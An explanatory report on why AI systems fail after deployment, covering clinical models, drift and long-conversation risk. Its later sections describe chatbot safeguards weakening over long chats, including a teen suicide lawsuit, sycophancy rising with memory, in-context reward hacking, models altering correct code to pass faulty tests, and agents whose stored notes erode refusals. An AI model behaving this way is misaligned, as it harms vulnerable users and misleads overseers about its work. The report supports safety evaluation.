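PPV stands for positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of other patients it does not flag. At Michigan, $\pi$ was 4.1% and specificity was 83%, so at 60% sensitivity only 13% of alerts were right. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, $\pi$ was 1.8%, but specificity was 96% and 20% of alerts were right. With Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, only 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right. A hospital could not have worked out its own specificity or share of correct alerts from another hospital's results.

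False alarms remain a burden, because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find each patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. All four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study cannot show how well it works without that step. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. They also warn that an alert may prompt a doctor to order tests and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

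A better model helps only the hospitals that switch to it. Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, were using the revised version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong quantity

The dispute over the sepsis model was about how to define an illness and when it begins. In another case, the developer had chosen to predict the cost of a patient's care instead of illness. The result was a widely used commercial score that US health systems use to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Because access to care is unequal, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally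 ill White patients, so the score made Black patients look healthier than they were.

A little algebra shows why a more accurate model would not have helped. Suppose that a patient in group $g$ has a level of need $n$, and that the health system spends $k_g$ on each unit of need. The patient's cost is then

$$c = k_g \, n$$

A perfect model of cost gives each patient a score of exactly $c$. If the programme admits everyone whose score is at least $t$, a patient gets in only if

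$$n \ge \frac{t}{k_g}$$

When patients qualify by predicted cost, those in a group with less spending per illness have to be sicker to qualify. In an invented example, the threshold is 7,000 dollars, and spending per chronic illness is 1,000 dollars in one group and 700 dollars in the other. A patient in the first group qualifies with seven illnesses, but a patient in the second needs ten. A developer who compared predicted costs with actual costs would find no error in either group.

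The same score could suit an insurer that needs to forecast its spending. It causes harm when a health system uses it to decide who is sick enough for help, because that use treats cost as a measure of need. Ordinary medical records contained evidence of the problem, but only someone who compared the scores with patients' illnesses would have seen it.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimates who would have been eligible under a fairer score, not how many people became sicker without the help. The researchers worked with the score's maker to test a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. It reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%.

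### Medical chatbots and the people who consult them

The eye model, the sepsis alarm and the care score all give their output to an organisation with professional staff, whereas a chatbot often gives its output straight to the patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK to test whether this helps. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.

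The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, so if about a third of the chatbot users succeeded, somewhat under half of the control group did. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

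The conversations help to explain the gap. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of them, depending on the model. When none came up, it was often because the user had left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later. Small omissions could change the advice. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

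More of the loss came later, when roughly half of the people whose conversations mentioned a relevant condition did not include one in their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. People without medical training had little basis for choosing among them.

Two common kinds of test would not have predicted these results. On medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, the models scored over 80% in several cases where fewer than 20% of the participants using them succeeded. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores were also unrelated to how difficult real people found each scenario. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend testing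 with real users before any public release in health care.

The experiment has limits. The participants were acting, for £2.25, and somebody in real pain might describe the symptoms more carefully or might panic. The researchers collected the data in late 2024, and all three models are far behind those people use now. A newer chatbot that asked better questions could recover much of the missing information, and one that gave a single clear recommendation might help people act on it. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether their users would do better too. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how people fare with current chatbots, but they are good evidence that a developer cannot assume users will do as well as the model does alone.

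### A breast-screening trial that tested the whole arrangement

Professionals do not automatically benefit from a good model either. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. To find out whether people and software work well together, someone has to test them together, as a Swedish trial of breast screening did.

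The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read the highest-risk ones. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of changing what the radiologists saw and how the clinic divided their work.

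Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, with no more false alarms. An interim analysis had already shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the cancer news service ecancer.

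The researchers also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next, which include tumours that the screening had missed. This is a more demanding measure than the number of cancers found, because a clinic can find more cancers by detecting slow-growing ones that might never have caused harm. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. The most cautious conclusion is that AI let radiologists do much less reading without missing more cancers, and may have helped them miss fewer.

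Even this result depends on the setting. The software would save less work in a clinic where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. A clinic with older X-ray machines might produce images that the software reads less well, as the Thai clinics did with photographs of the eye. The trial gives such clinics a good reason to try the system and a model for testing it, but it cannot replace a local check.

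### What the failures share, and how common they are

In all four failures, the usual test measured something that came before the harm, and often measured it correctly. Google's model could read eye images, and the care score predicted cost well. Running the same tests on more data would probably have produced equally reassuring results. Researchers found the problems by watching nurses at work, discarding scores that came too late to be useful, comparing costs with illnesses, and asking members of the public to use the chatbot.

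The cases do not show how common such failures are. They are well known partly because the results were striking and the systems were important. Four failures among 40 systems in use could have produced the same four papers as four among 40,000. Published studies can also make failures seem more or less common than they are, because a system that works as expected may attract little attention and a failure that nobody measures does not get published. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without first checking them on their own patients, so some failures probably go unnoticed.

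Mistakes are also unusually easy to detect in health care, because a hospital eventually learns whether a patient had sepsis, while an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. A reliable estimate of the failure rate would require a random sample of the systems in use, including ones that nobody suspects, with the same measurements at each site. The studies of Epic's model across several hospitals are a step toward this, but they cover only one company's product, mostly at hospitals with researchers who could examine it.

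## How can an unchanged model become less safe?

A hospital that checks a model on its own patients learns how well it works on the patients of that year. Later patients may differ, even if nobody changes the model. Its average error at time $t$ is

$$R_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\,[\,\ell(f(x), y)\,]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The joint distribution $P_t(x,y)$ is how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs at time $t$. When $f$ stays the same, the average error can rise only if $P_t$ changes.

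### Three kinds of change

The joint distribution splits into two factors in either of two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$, the mix of inputs, while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a clinic's patients might become older on average while the risk of disease at each age stays the same. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of patients under 65 and 15% of older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%, the overall error rate rises from 7% to 11%, even though the model is as accurate as before within each age group.

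Label shift is a change in $P(y)$, how common each answer is, while $P(x \mid y)$, the distribution of inputs for each answer, stays the same. For example, a larger share of patients have flu in winter than in summer, but flu causes the same symptoms in both seasons.

Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. If rents in a city rise from 400 to 450 euros per room, a model's estimate of 1,200 euros for a three-room flat becomes 150 euros too low. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* gives the example of radiologists changing their minds about which marks on a scan indicate disease.

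These categories overlap. When flu becomes more common, a cough is more likely to mean flu, so label shift usually changes $P(y \mid x)$ too. The distinction is still useful because the corrections differ. If only the frequency of flu has changed, a developer can correct the predictions using just the new frequency, but if the symptoms have changed as well, the developer needs new cases with known diagnoses. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that correcting for any shift is impossible without some assumption about what has stayed the same.

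### When a disease becomes rarer

Suppose a screening model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The model flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so 47% of its alarms are right. Some years later, only 20 patients in 1,000 have the disease. The same model flags 16 of them, along with 98 of the 980 healthy patients, so only 14% of its alarms are right.

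The sepsis alerts differed between hospitals in the same way, but here the change happens over time in one place. Only $\pi$, the share of patients with the disease, has changed in the PPV formula.

Whether the screening has become less safe depends on which harm is considered. The model now misses 4 patients in 1,000 instead of 20, but staff who find that six alarms in seven are false may stop taking them seriously. If the disease became more common instead, each alarm would be more likely to be correct, but the model would miss more patients. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software for detecting early cancer of the gullet, describes changes in disease prevalence as a problem that developers often neglect.

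The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses a risk score to estimate the chance that a patient will go into hospital or die within 90 days, and calculates it for more than five million people. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the original formula to patient records from 2016 to 2020. Over that period, the share of patients who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and the share of alarms that were correct fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, although overall accuracy hardly changed.

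The way the VA uses the score explains most of this fall. For several purposes it treats the 10% of patients with the highest scores as high-risk, however many of them are likely to need hospital care. The share of correct alarms is therefore

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{0.10}$$

Sensitivity was about 48% at both the start and end of the period, which gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 18% when prevalence ($\pi$) is 3.8% and 14% when it is 3.0%. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs that had changed most, the decline was no smaller.

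The researchers found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. Most of the change came with the COVID-19 pandemic, possibly because quarantine measures kept people out of hospital. A flagged patient who was ill enough for admission but stayed at home would count as a false alarm, so some of the apparent errors may reflect a change in who went to hospital rather than in who was ill.

The VA also uses the high-risk group to check what share of seriously ill patients receive palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering. That share stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. But among the high-risk patients who received this care, the share who were false alarms rose from 61% to 69%. A manager who looked only at the main figure would have missed this rise. The study did not measure whether anyone received worse care.

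### The right order, the wrong probabilities

AUROC, the measure in the dispute over the sepsis alarm, depends only on how a model ranks people. A model can still rank people correctly after its probabilities become wrong. When a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk will have the outcome. Calibration matters to a lender that sets interest rates by the probability of default, or to a hospital that acts whenever a patient's risk exceeds 20%.

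Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, but the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted probabilities were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. If this were a pure label shift, the correct odds of default would have risen by the same factor for every loan:

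$$\frac{0.233/0.767}{0.156/0.844} \approx 1.64$$

The model should then have predicted a risk of about 15% for loans it rated at 10%, and about 29% for loans it rated at 20%. The order of the loans stays the same, so AUROC does not detect the problem. A single correction to all the predictions reduced the average error to between 0.5 and 3 points. But the correction used the actual default rate for 2016, which a lender would not have known when it made the loans.

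Nobody had deployed these models. The cause of the higher default rate is also uncertain, because the dataset includes only loans with a final outcome. A loan that defaults early may have a final outcome sooner than one the borrower is still repaying, so the later data could overstate the default rate.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in routine clinical use for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. The table gives results from pre-release tests, the first six months of use, and the months after. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated.

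| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Help with diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk from medical images | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two systems, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while AUROC had barely changed. The decline was linked more closely to missing and late data than to changes in the patient population. The gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished staff notes. The model can therefore have less information about a patient who is just as ill as before. These are associations in four systems at one organisation, so they do not prove that missing data caused the decline. But a hospital can count missing inputs on the day they occur, which makes them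 a useful early warning.

### Do most models get worse with age?

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), the source of the best-known figure on this question, found that performance degraded over time in 91% of the cases examined. The study used 32 datasets: two weather series from Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports, and the prices of 11 shares. It tested four common types of model on each dataset, from a simple linear formula to a neural network, for a total of 128 combinations.

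The researchers then ran 20,000 simulated deployments. Each one picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from some time later. With $\Delta$ for the time since training and MSE for the mean squared error, the measure was

$$E_{\text{rel}}(\Delta) = \frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+\Delta)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}$$

so a value of 2 means that the error has doubled.

The errors changed over time in different ways. Some rose slowly, some stayed low for a long time before rising sharply, and some rose and fell with the seasons. In other cases the typical error remained fairly small but the gap between the best and worst results widened, which an average would hide. On one dataset, a neural network predicted well for a year and then failed, while a linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. A fixed retraining schedule could therefore be too slow for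 one model and unnecessary for another.

People often read too much into the 91%. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) cites the study to support a statement that most clinical AI models become substantially less effective within years of deployment. But only four of the study's 32 datasets came from health care, and they concerned waiting times. The deployments were simulated, and the 91% is the share of combinations that degraded, not the share of real systems that degrade or the amount of accuracy lost. The study set no minimum decline for counting a model as degraded, and some of its models stayed accurate for years. However, the researchers deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes, so their results may understate what happens in a crisis such as a pandemic.

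A rising error can also mean that the task has become harder. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, warn that people often misread falling accuracy for this reason. In a turbulent year, even a newly trained model may predict share prices badly. Developers can find out by comparing the old model with a new one on the same recent data. When Shoeibi and colleagues did this with loans, the new models' AUROC was only 0.013 higher on average, so retraining would have improved the ranking very little.

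Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. Strictly speaking, this can't be right, because the expected error of an unchanged model depends only on $P_t$. Their results do support the narrower conclusion that how much the data appear to have changed isn't enough to predict how much a model's performance will decline.

### Why drift is hard to detect

One way to look for drift is to compare recent inputs with the training data. For a single input such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works out the share of patients below every possible age in each dataset and takes the largest difference:

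$$D = \max_z \,|F_{\text{train}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)|$$

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare the ages of patients in the training data with those of recent patients. Its statistic, $D$, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the patients in the training data were under 65 and only 45% of recent patients are, $D$ is at least 0.15. With $n$ patients in each dataset, the usual threshold for statistical significance is about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, which is about 0.19 for 100 patients and 0.002 for a million. The test can therefore miss a large change at a small clinic and flag a trivial one at a large bank.

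*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply chain models in use, where every statistical test for change was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. Tests can also miss changes when samples are small. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), a method that compares whole images detected a 40% increase in the share of male patients when each group had 4,000 chest X-rays, but not when each had 500. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

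Some shifts are harmless because the model's predictions don't depend on what has changed. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two models that read chest X-rays. Each model converts an image into 1,024 numbers, then calculates its predictions from them. The researchers altered these numbers in six ways that cancelled out in the final calculation, so the predictions stayed the same. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

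Concept drift causes the opposite failure, because the inputs can look normal while the correct answers change. Solozobov altered the outcomes in a set of 1.37 million loans without changing the borrowers' details. Four monitors that used only the inputs and predictions showed no change, because neither had changed. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor that uses disagreement between models to flag only harmful shifts, but its guarantees hold only under certain assumptions. No method can detect a change in $P(y \mid x)$ alone without some information about the correct answers.

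The other approach is to track the model's errors, which does require correct answers, and these often arrive late. According to Solozobov, a bank may wait 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and one to three years to learn whether a borrower repaid a loan. By then the model may have made thousands more decisions. Its predictions can also influence the outcomes that people later use to judge them.

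A deployer can speed this up by asking experts to check a random sample of recent cases. The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 cases and a true error rate of 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the check could easily miss a rise to 15%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking the cases that look least like the training data. This may reveal problems sooner, but because those cases are unusual, their error rate is not a good estimate of the overall rate.

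Even prompt and accurate answers may not help if the measure is too broad. When COVID-19 reached the hospitals that Kore and colleagues studied, the model's average AUROC across 14 conditions stayed almost level. Their monitor of images and predictions did detect a change, though with a delay. A measure of how well a model recognises a fixed list of conditions provides little information about how it handles a new disease.

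### What drift means for a language model

The inputs to a chatbot change when different people start using it or when existing users ask for different things. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants discussed a wider range of topics with ChatGPT over time and had more conversations about health and mental health. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traced trends in Bing Copilot use to differences between people who had started using it at different times, rather than to changes in individual behaviour. A developer who sees more medical questions therefore can't assume they come from experienced users who know the chatbot's limits.

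Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested how much changes in users' requests affect the quality of a model's answers. They fine-tuned small language models on real requests from one period, place or group of users, and tested them on requests from another. On average, GPT-4o judged these models' answers worse in 73% of comparisons with models trained on requests like those in the test. The study did not measure whether the answers were dangerous, and the effect may be smaller for large general-purpose models because their training is more varied. The result is most relevant to companies that fine-tune a small model for a particular group of customers.

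A language model's knowledge also goes out of date, because its weights contain no information about events after its training data ends. Until 1 January 2025, a German tenant who objected to an eviction notice on grounds of hardship had to send a signed letter, but now an email is enough. A model trained before the change might wrongly tell a tenant that an emailed objection is invalid. This is an example of concept drift, in which the correct answer to the same question changes.

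*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on 312 questions about German law. Models without access to outside documents did badly on rules that had changed after their training. Web search helped unreliably, and it also led models to apply new rules to old cases. One question involved a blood test from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017. German police then needed a judge's order for the test, unless waiting would have put the evidence at risk. A change that August removed the requirement, so a model applying the new rule to the March test would get the answer wrong. The most reliable approach was to work out the date of the events first and then search only the laws in force on that date.

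Many products do something similar with retrieval, in which the system searches a store of documents and gives the relevant ones to the model along with the question. This lets a deployer update the system's information without retraining, but, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* points out, a change to the documents can also alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes an experiment in which outdated documents led models to abandon answers they had originally got right. A pharmacy could cause the same problem by adding a new dosing leaflet but leaving the old one in the document store. Larger models in the experiment did better when the text stated explicitly when the old information had stopped applying, so including this may partly solve the problem.

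Monitoring can detect some of these changes. A developer can count medical questions, and a deployer can log edits to its documents. But a developer rarely finds out whether an answer was correct, because the tenant who gives up on a valid objection has no reason to report the answer. Repeating an old test can even make the problem worse. If the test's expected answer to the tenancy question still reflects the law in 2024, a model with outdated knowledge would pass and a model that knew the current law would fail.

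## How does risk build up over long conversations and in systems that remember?

A chatbot's model normally takes in the whole conversation each time it writes a reply, so its fiftieth reply depends on far more text than its first, even though the model's weights stay the same. Many chatbots also give the model notes from earlier conversations with the same user, and some agents give it records of how their past tasks turned out. Any of this text can change how a system behaves, including how reliably it follows its safety training.

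### When safeguards weaken

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. According to OpenAI, this happens because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as the exchange grows. The model's weights do not change during a conversation, so "degrade" here means that the training has less effect on the replies.

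On the same day, Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The parents found conversations going back months. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son advice about suicide and discouraged him from telling them how he felt, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

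OpenAI's statement about long conversations was general and admitted none of this. In November 2025 the company denied in court that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The number of referrals does not show whether the safeguards worked, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline in a hundred messages and still give a harmful answer in another. Even a harmful answer would not prove that the chatbot caused the death.

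### Why tests of single messages miss the problem

Let $p_t$ be the probability that a chatbot's reply number $t$ is unsafe, given that all its earlier replies were safe. The probability of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation with $n$ replies is then

$$P_n = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - p_t)$$

A test that sends the chatbot one message and scores the answer estimates only $p_1$, the probability that the first reply is unsafe. As an invented example, suppose $p_1$ is 0.1%. If the probability stays at that level for every reply, a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance of containing an unsafe one. If it rises steadily to 1% by the last reply, the chance is 67%. The chatbot would score 99.9% on the single-message test in both cases.

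Researchers have begun to run longer tests. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), openly available models gave safe responses 85% to 100% of the time on the first turn, much as they do on single-message benchmarks, but these results did not reliably predict how the models behaved in later turns. Most tests with more than one turn use scripted dialogues of only three to ten turns, which is very short compared with months of chatting.

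A long conversation can also go wrong without containing a message that a safety filter would block. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) tested models in simulated mental health conversations in which the patient's problems gradually got worse. The researchers looked for statements about self-harm, but also for replies that guaranteed a good outcome, took over the role of a professional, or hinted at an exclusive relationship with the patient. One such reply might seem only a little too warm, but similar replies over several weeks could lead a patient to stop seeing a therapist.

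It is less clear why safeguards weaken. Developers may have trained their models mostly on short conversations, so a very long one is unfamiliar input. The model may also continue a pattern in its own earlier replies, so each small concession makes the next more likely. Training on longer conversations should help a great deal if unfamiliar length is the main cause, but if the main cause is the pattern of concessions, a developer might do better to restart the model with a short summary of the conversation.

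### OpenAI's repairs

By October 2025, OpenAI had built a test from long conversations in which its models were likely to fail. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on longer conversations. OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use, because the cases are chosen to be difficult.

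Signs of risk can also be spread across separate conversations. Someone might describe suicidal thoughts on Monday and then, in a new chat on Thursday, ask a question that looks harmless unless the system has some record of the first conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy called safety summaries. When a conversation raises a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or violence, a separate model trained for the purpose writes a short factual note. ChatGPT can use the note in later conversations if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation.

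In OpenAI's tests of single long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others, which the company credits to new policies and training. In its tests across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI had also trained the model to use earlier context more carefully, so the improvements across conversations may not be due to the summaries alone.

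OpenAI measured all four improvements on its own hard cases and gave no starting rates. The gains are probably relative, though OpenAI does not say so. If the model had responded safely in 40% of the long self-harm conversations before the update, a relative gain of 50% would bring it to 60%, and a gain of 50 percentage points would bring it to 90%. Either would be a substantial improvement, but the first would still leave four in ten of these conversations without a safe response.

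The notes can contain mistakes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could do more damage than an error in a reply, because it may affect several later conversations that the user has no reason to connect with the one that produced the note.

### Does a chatbot agree more with people it knows?

Most chatbot memory exists to make answers more personal. But a chatbot that has learned what a user likes to hear might become more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

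Jain, Park and colleagues tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). They asked 38 students at US colleges to use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. Each student sent an average of 90 messages in one continuous conversation. Records of such long conversations are rare. In WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations often used in research, the average interaction lasts only 2.5 turns.

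The researchers then took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum's readers had decided that the poster had behaved badly. Five models answered questions based on these conflicts with no other text, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that a model extracted from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the person had done something wrong. The table shows how often answers were sycophantic without context, and the estimated change in percentage points when the model had context.

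| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

A developer who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with an empty memory would have found that it told about three in ten people what they wanted to hear, compared with about seven or eight in ten when it had a memory profile.

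In three of the models, a short profile had a larger effect than the full history, which is surprising because the profile contains less information. One likely reason is that the researchers supplied the profile with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have mattered more than the facts about the student. When the researchers gave the models unrelated factual conversations of the same length, Llama 4 Scout's sycophancy rose by 15 points and Gemini's by 9, which also suggests that personal details are not the whole explanation. Jain and colleagues found no significant link between the increase in sycophancy and how well a model had understood a student's personality.

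The students rated how closely each political explanation matched their own views. Adding their history made no significant difference on average, but when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the match was closer by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Users would find this hard to notice, because an answer can match their views without stating any agreement.

The study tested the models on real conversations, but in a laboratory setting. The researchers could not study the memory features of commercial chatbots directly, and those features may select and use information more carefully than the researchers' method did. Another language model served as the judge, and it agreed with the majority of human raters 81.5% of the time. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant increase in sycophancy, so extra context does not inevitably make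 a model more sycophantic. Still, developers can only find out whether their own systems have the problem by testing them with memory switched on.

### How an agent can exploit its own feedback

An agent can act on what it has stored, so a bad habit in its memory can lead it to spend money or run faulty code. Most evidence about this comes from laboratory experiments with simulated users and artificial tasks.

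Early research focused on reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Reward hacking was already known from training, where it shapes a model's weights. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that something similar, which they called in-context reward hacking, can happen while the weights stay fixed.

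The experiment started with a personal essay from a student's college application. One copy of GPT-3.5, the judge, scored the essay from 1 to 10 against written criteria and suggested improvements. A second copy, the author, used the comments to rewrite it. The judge then scored the new version, and the cycle continued for five rounds. People with a background in the humanities separately scored each version by the same criteria, without seeing the other versions of that essay.

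The judge's scores rose well above the human ones. By the last round the human scores were falling, while the judge's remained high. The judge's score $s$ can be written as

$$s = q + e$$

where $q$ is the quality that the human readers would see and $e$ is the judge's error. The author can raise $s$ by improving the essay or by making changes that the judge wrongly likes. After the easy improvements, such as correcting the grammar, more of the gain may come from $e$.

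Another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflated scores therefore came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using a language model as judge. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the author could see different amounts of the history. A developer could check the final version with a judge that has not seen the earlier rounds.

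Pan and colleagues saw a smaller effect with GPT-4. Both models are now very old, but newer ones still have the problem. *COBALT* (2026) gave newer models programming tasks in which some of the tests were wrong, so a model that had written a correct program received misleading feedback. Even the latest models in the study often changed their correct programs to satisfy the faulty tests.

### Four ways for an agent to change itself

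Some agents store what they learn for use in later tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when this kind of self-improvement causes harm that nobody intended. They tested four parts of an agent that can change: its memory, tools, workflow and underlying model.

To test memory, the researchers used a programming agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder model. The agent worked through a set of software repair tasks three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. When asked to write harmful programs, it refused 99.4% of requests before it had any notes and 54.4% with the notes in its context. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because many of its attempts failed. The repair tasks had nothing to do with harmful requests, so a developer who read the notes might have seen no reason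 for concern.

A second memory experiment tested whether agents would learn bad shortcuts from past success. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a record of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In customer service, for example, the record might associate refunds with high ratings, and the agent might then offer a refund to someone who had not asked for one. None of the seven models acted unsafely without the records, but leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more than 60% of cases with them. The researchers designed the records to contain a tempting shortcut, so the figure measures how easily the models follow one, not how often an agent would encounter one.

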